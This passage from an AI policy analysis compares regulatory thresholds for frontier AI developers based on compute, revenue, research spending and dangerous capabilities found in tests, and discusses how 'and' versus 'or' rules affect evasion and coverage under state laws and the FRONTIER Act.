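| Research spending above $1 billion a year | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compute *and* revenue (state laws) | Unclear | No | No |
| Compute, revenue *and* spending (FRONTIER Act) | Unclear | No | No |
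| Compute *or* research spending | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compute, research spending *or* a dangerous ability in tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone tests the model |

An "and" rule keeps the list of regulated developers short and protects small firms, but a developer can escape it by failing whichever test is easiest to fail. Giving up revenue is expensive for a company that sells its models, while keeping each model below 10^26 FLOP may cost much less if distillation or extra inference makes up for the smaller training run. A rich company would probably find it easiest to avoid the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers by staying below the compute threshold.

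An "or" rule is harder to escape because a developer has to stay below every threshold to avoid it. It also covers more companies that pose little risk, such as one that spends $1.1 billion a year on many medium-sized models, none close to the best. That matters less if the first duties are light. A law could require any developer that crosses either the compute or the spending threshold to register and report its totals, and require audits only for those that cross both or whose models show a dangerous ability. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer that claims to be below the spending threshold doesn't have to file figures to support the claim.
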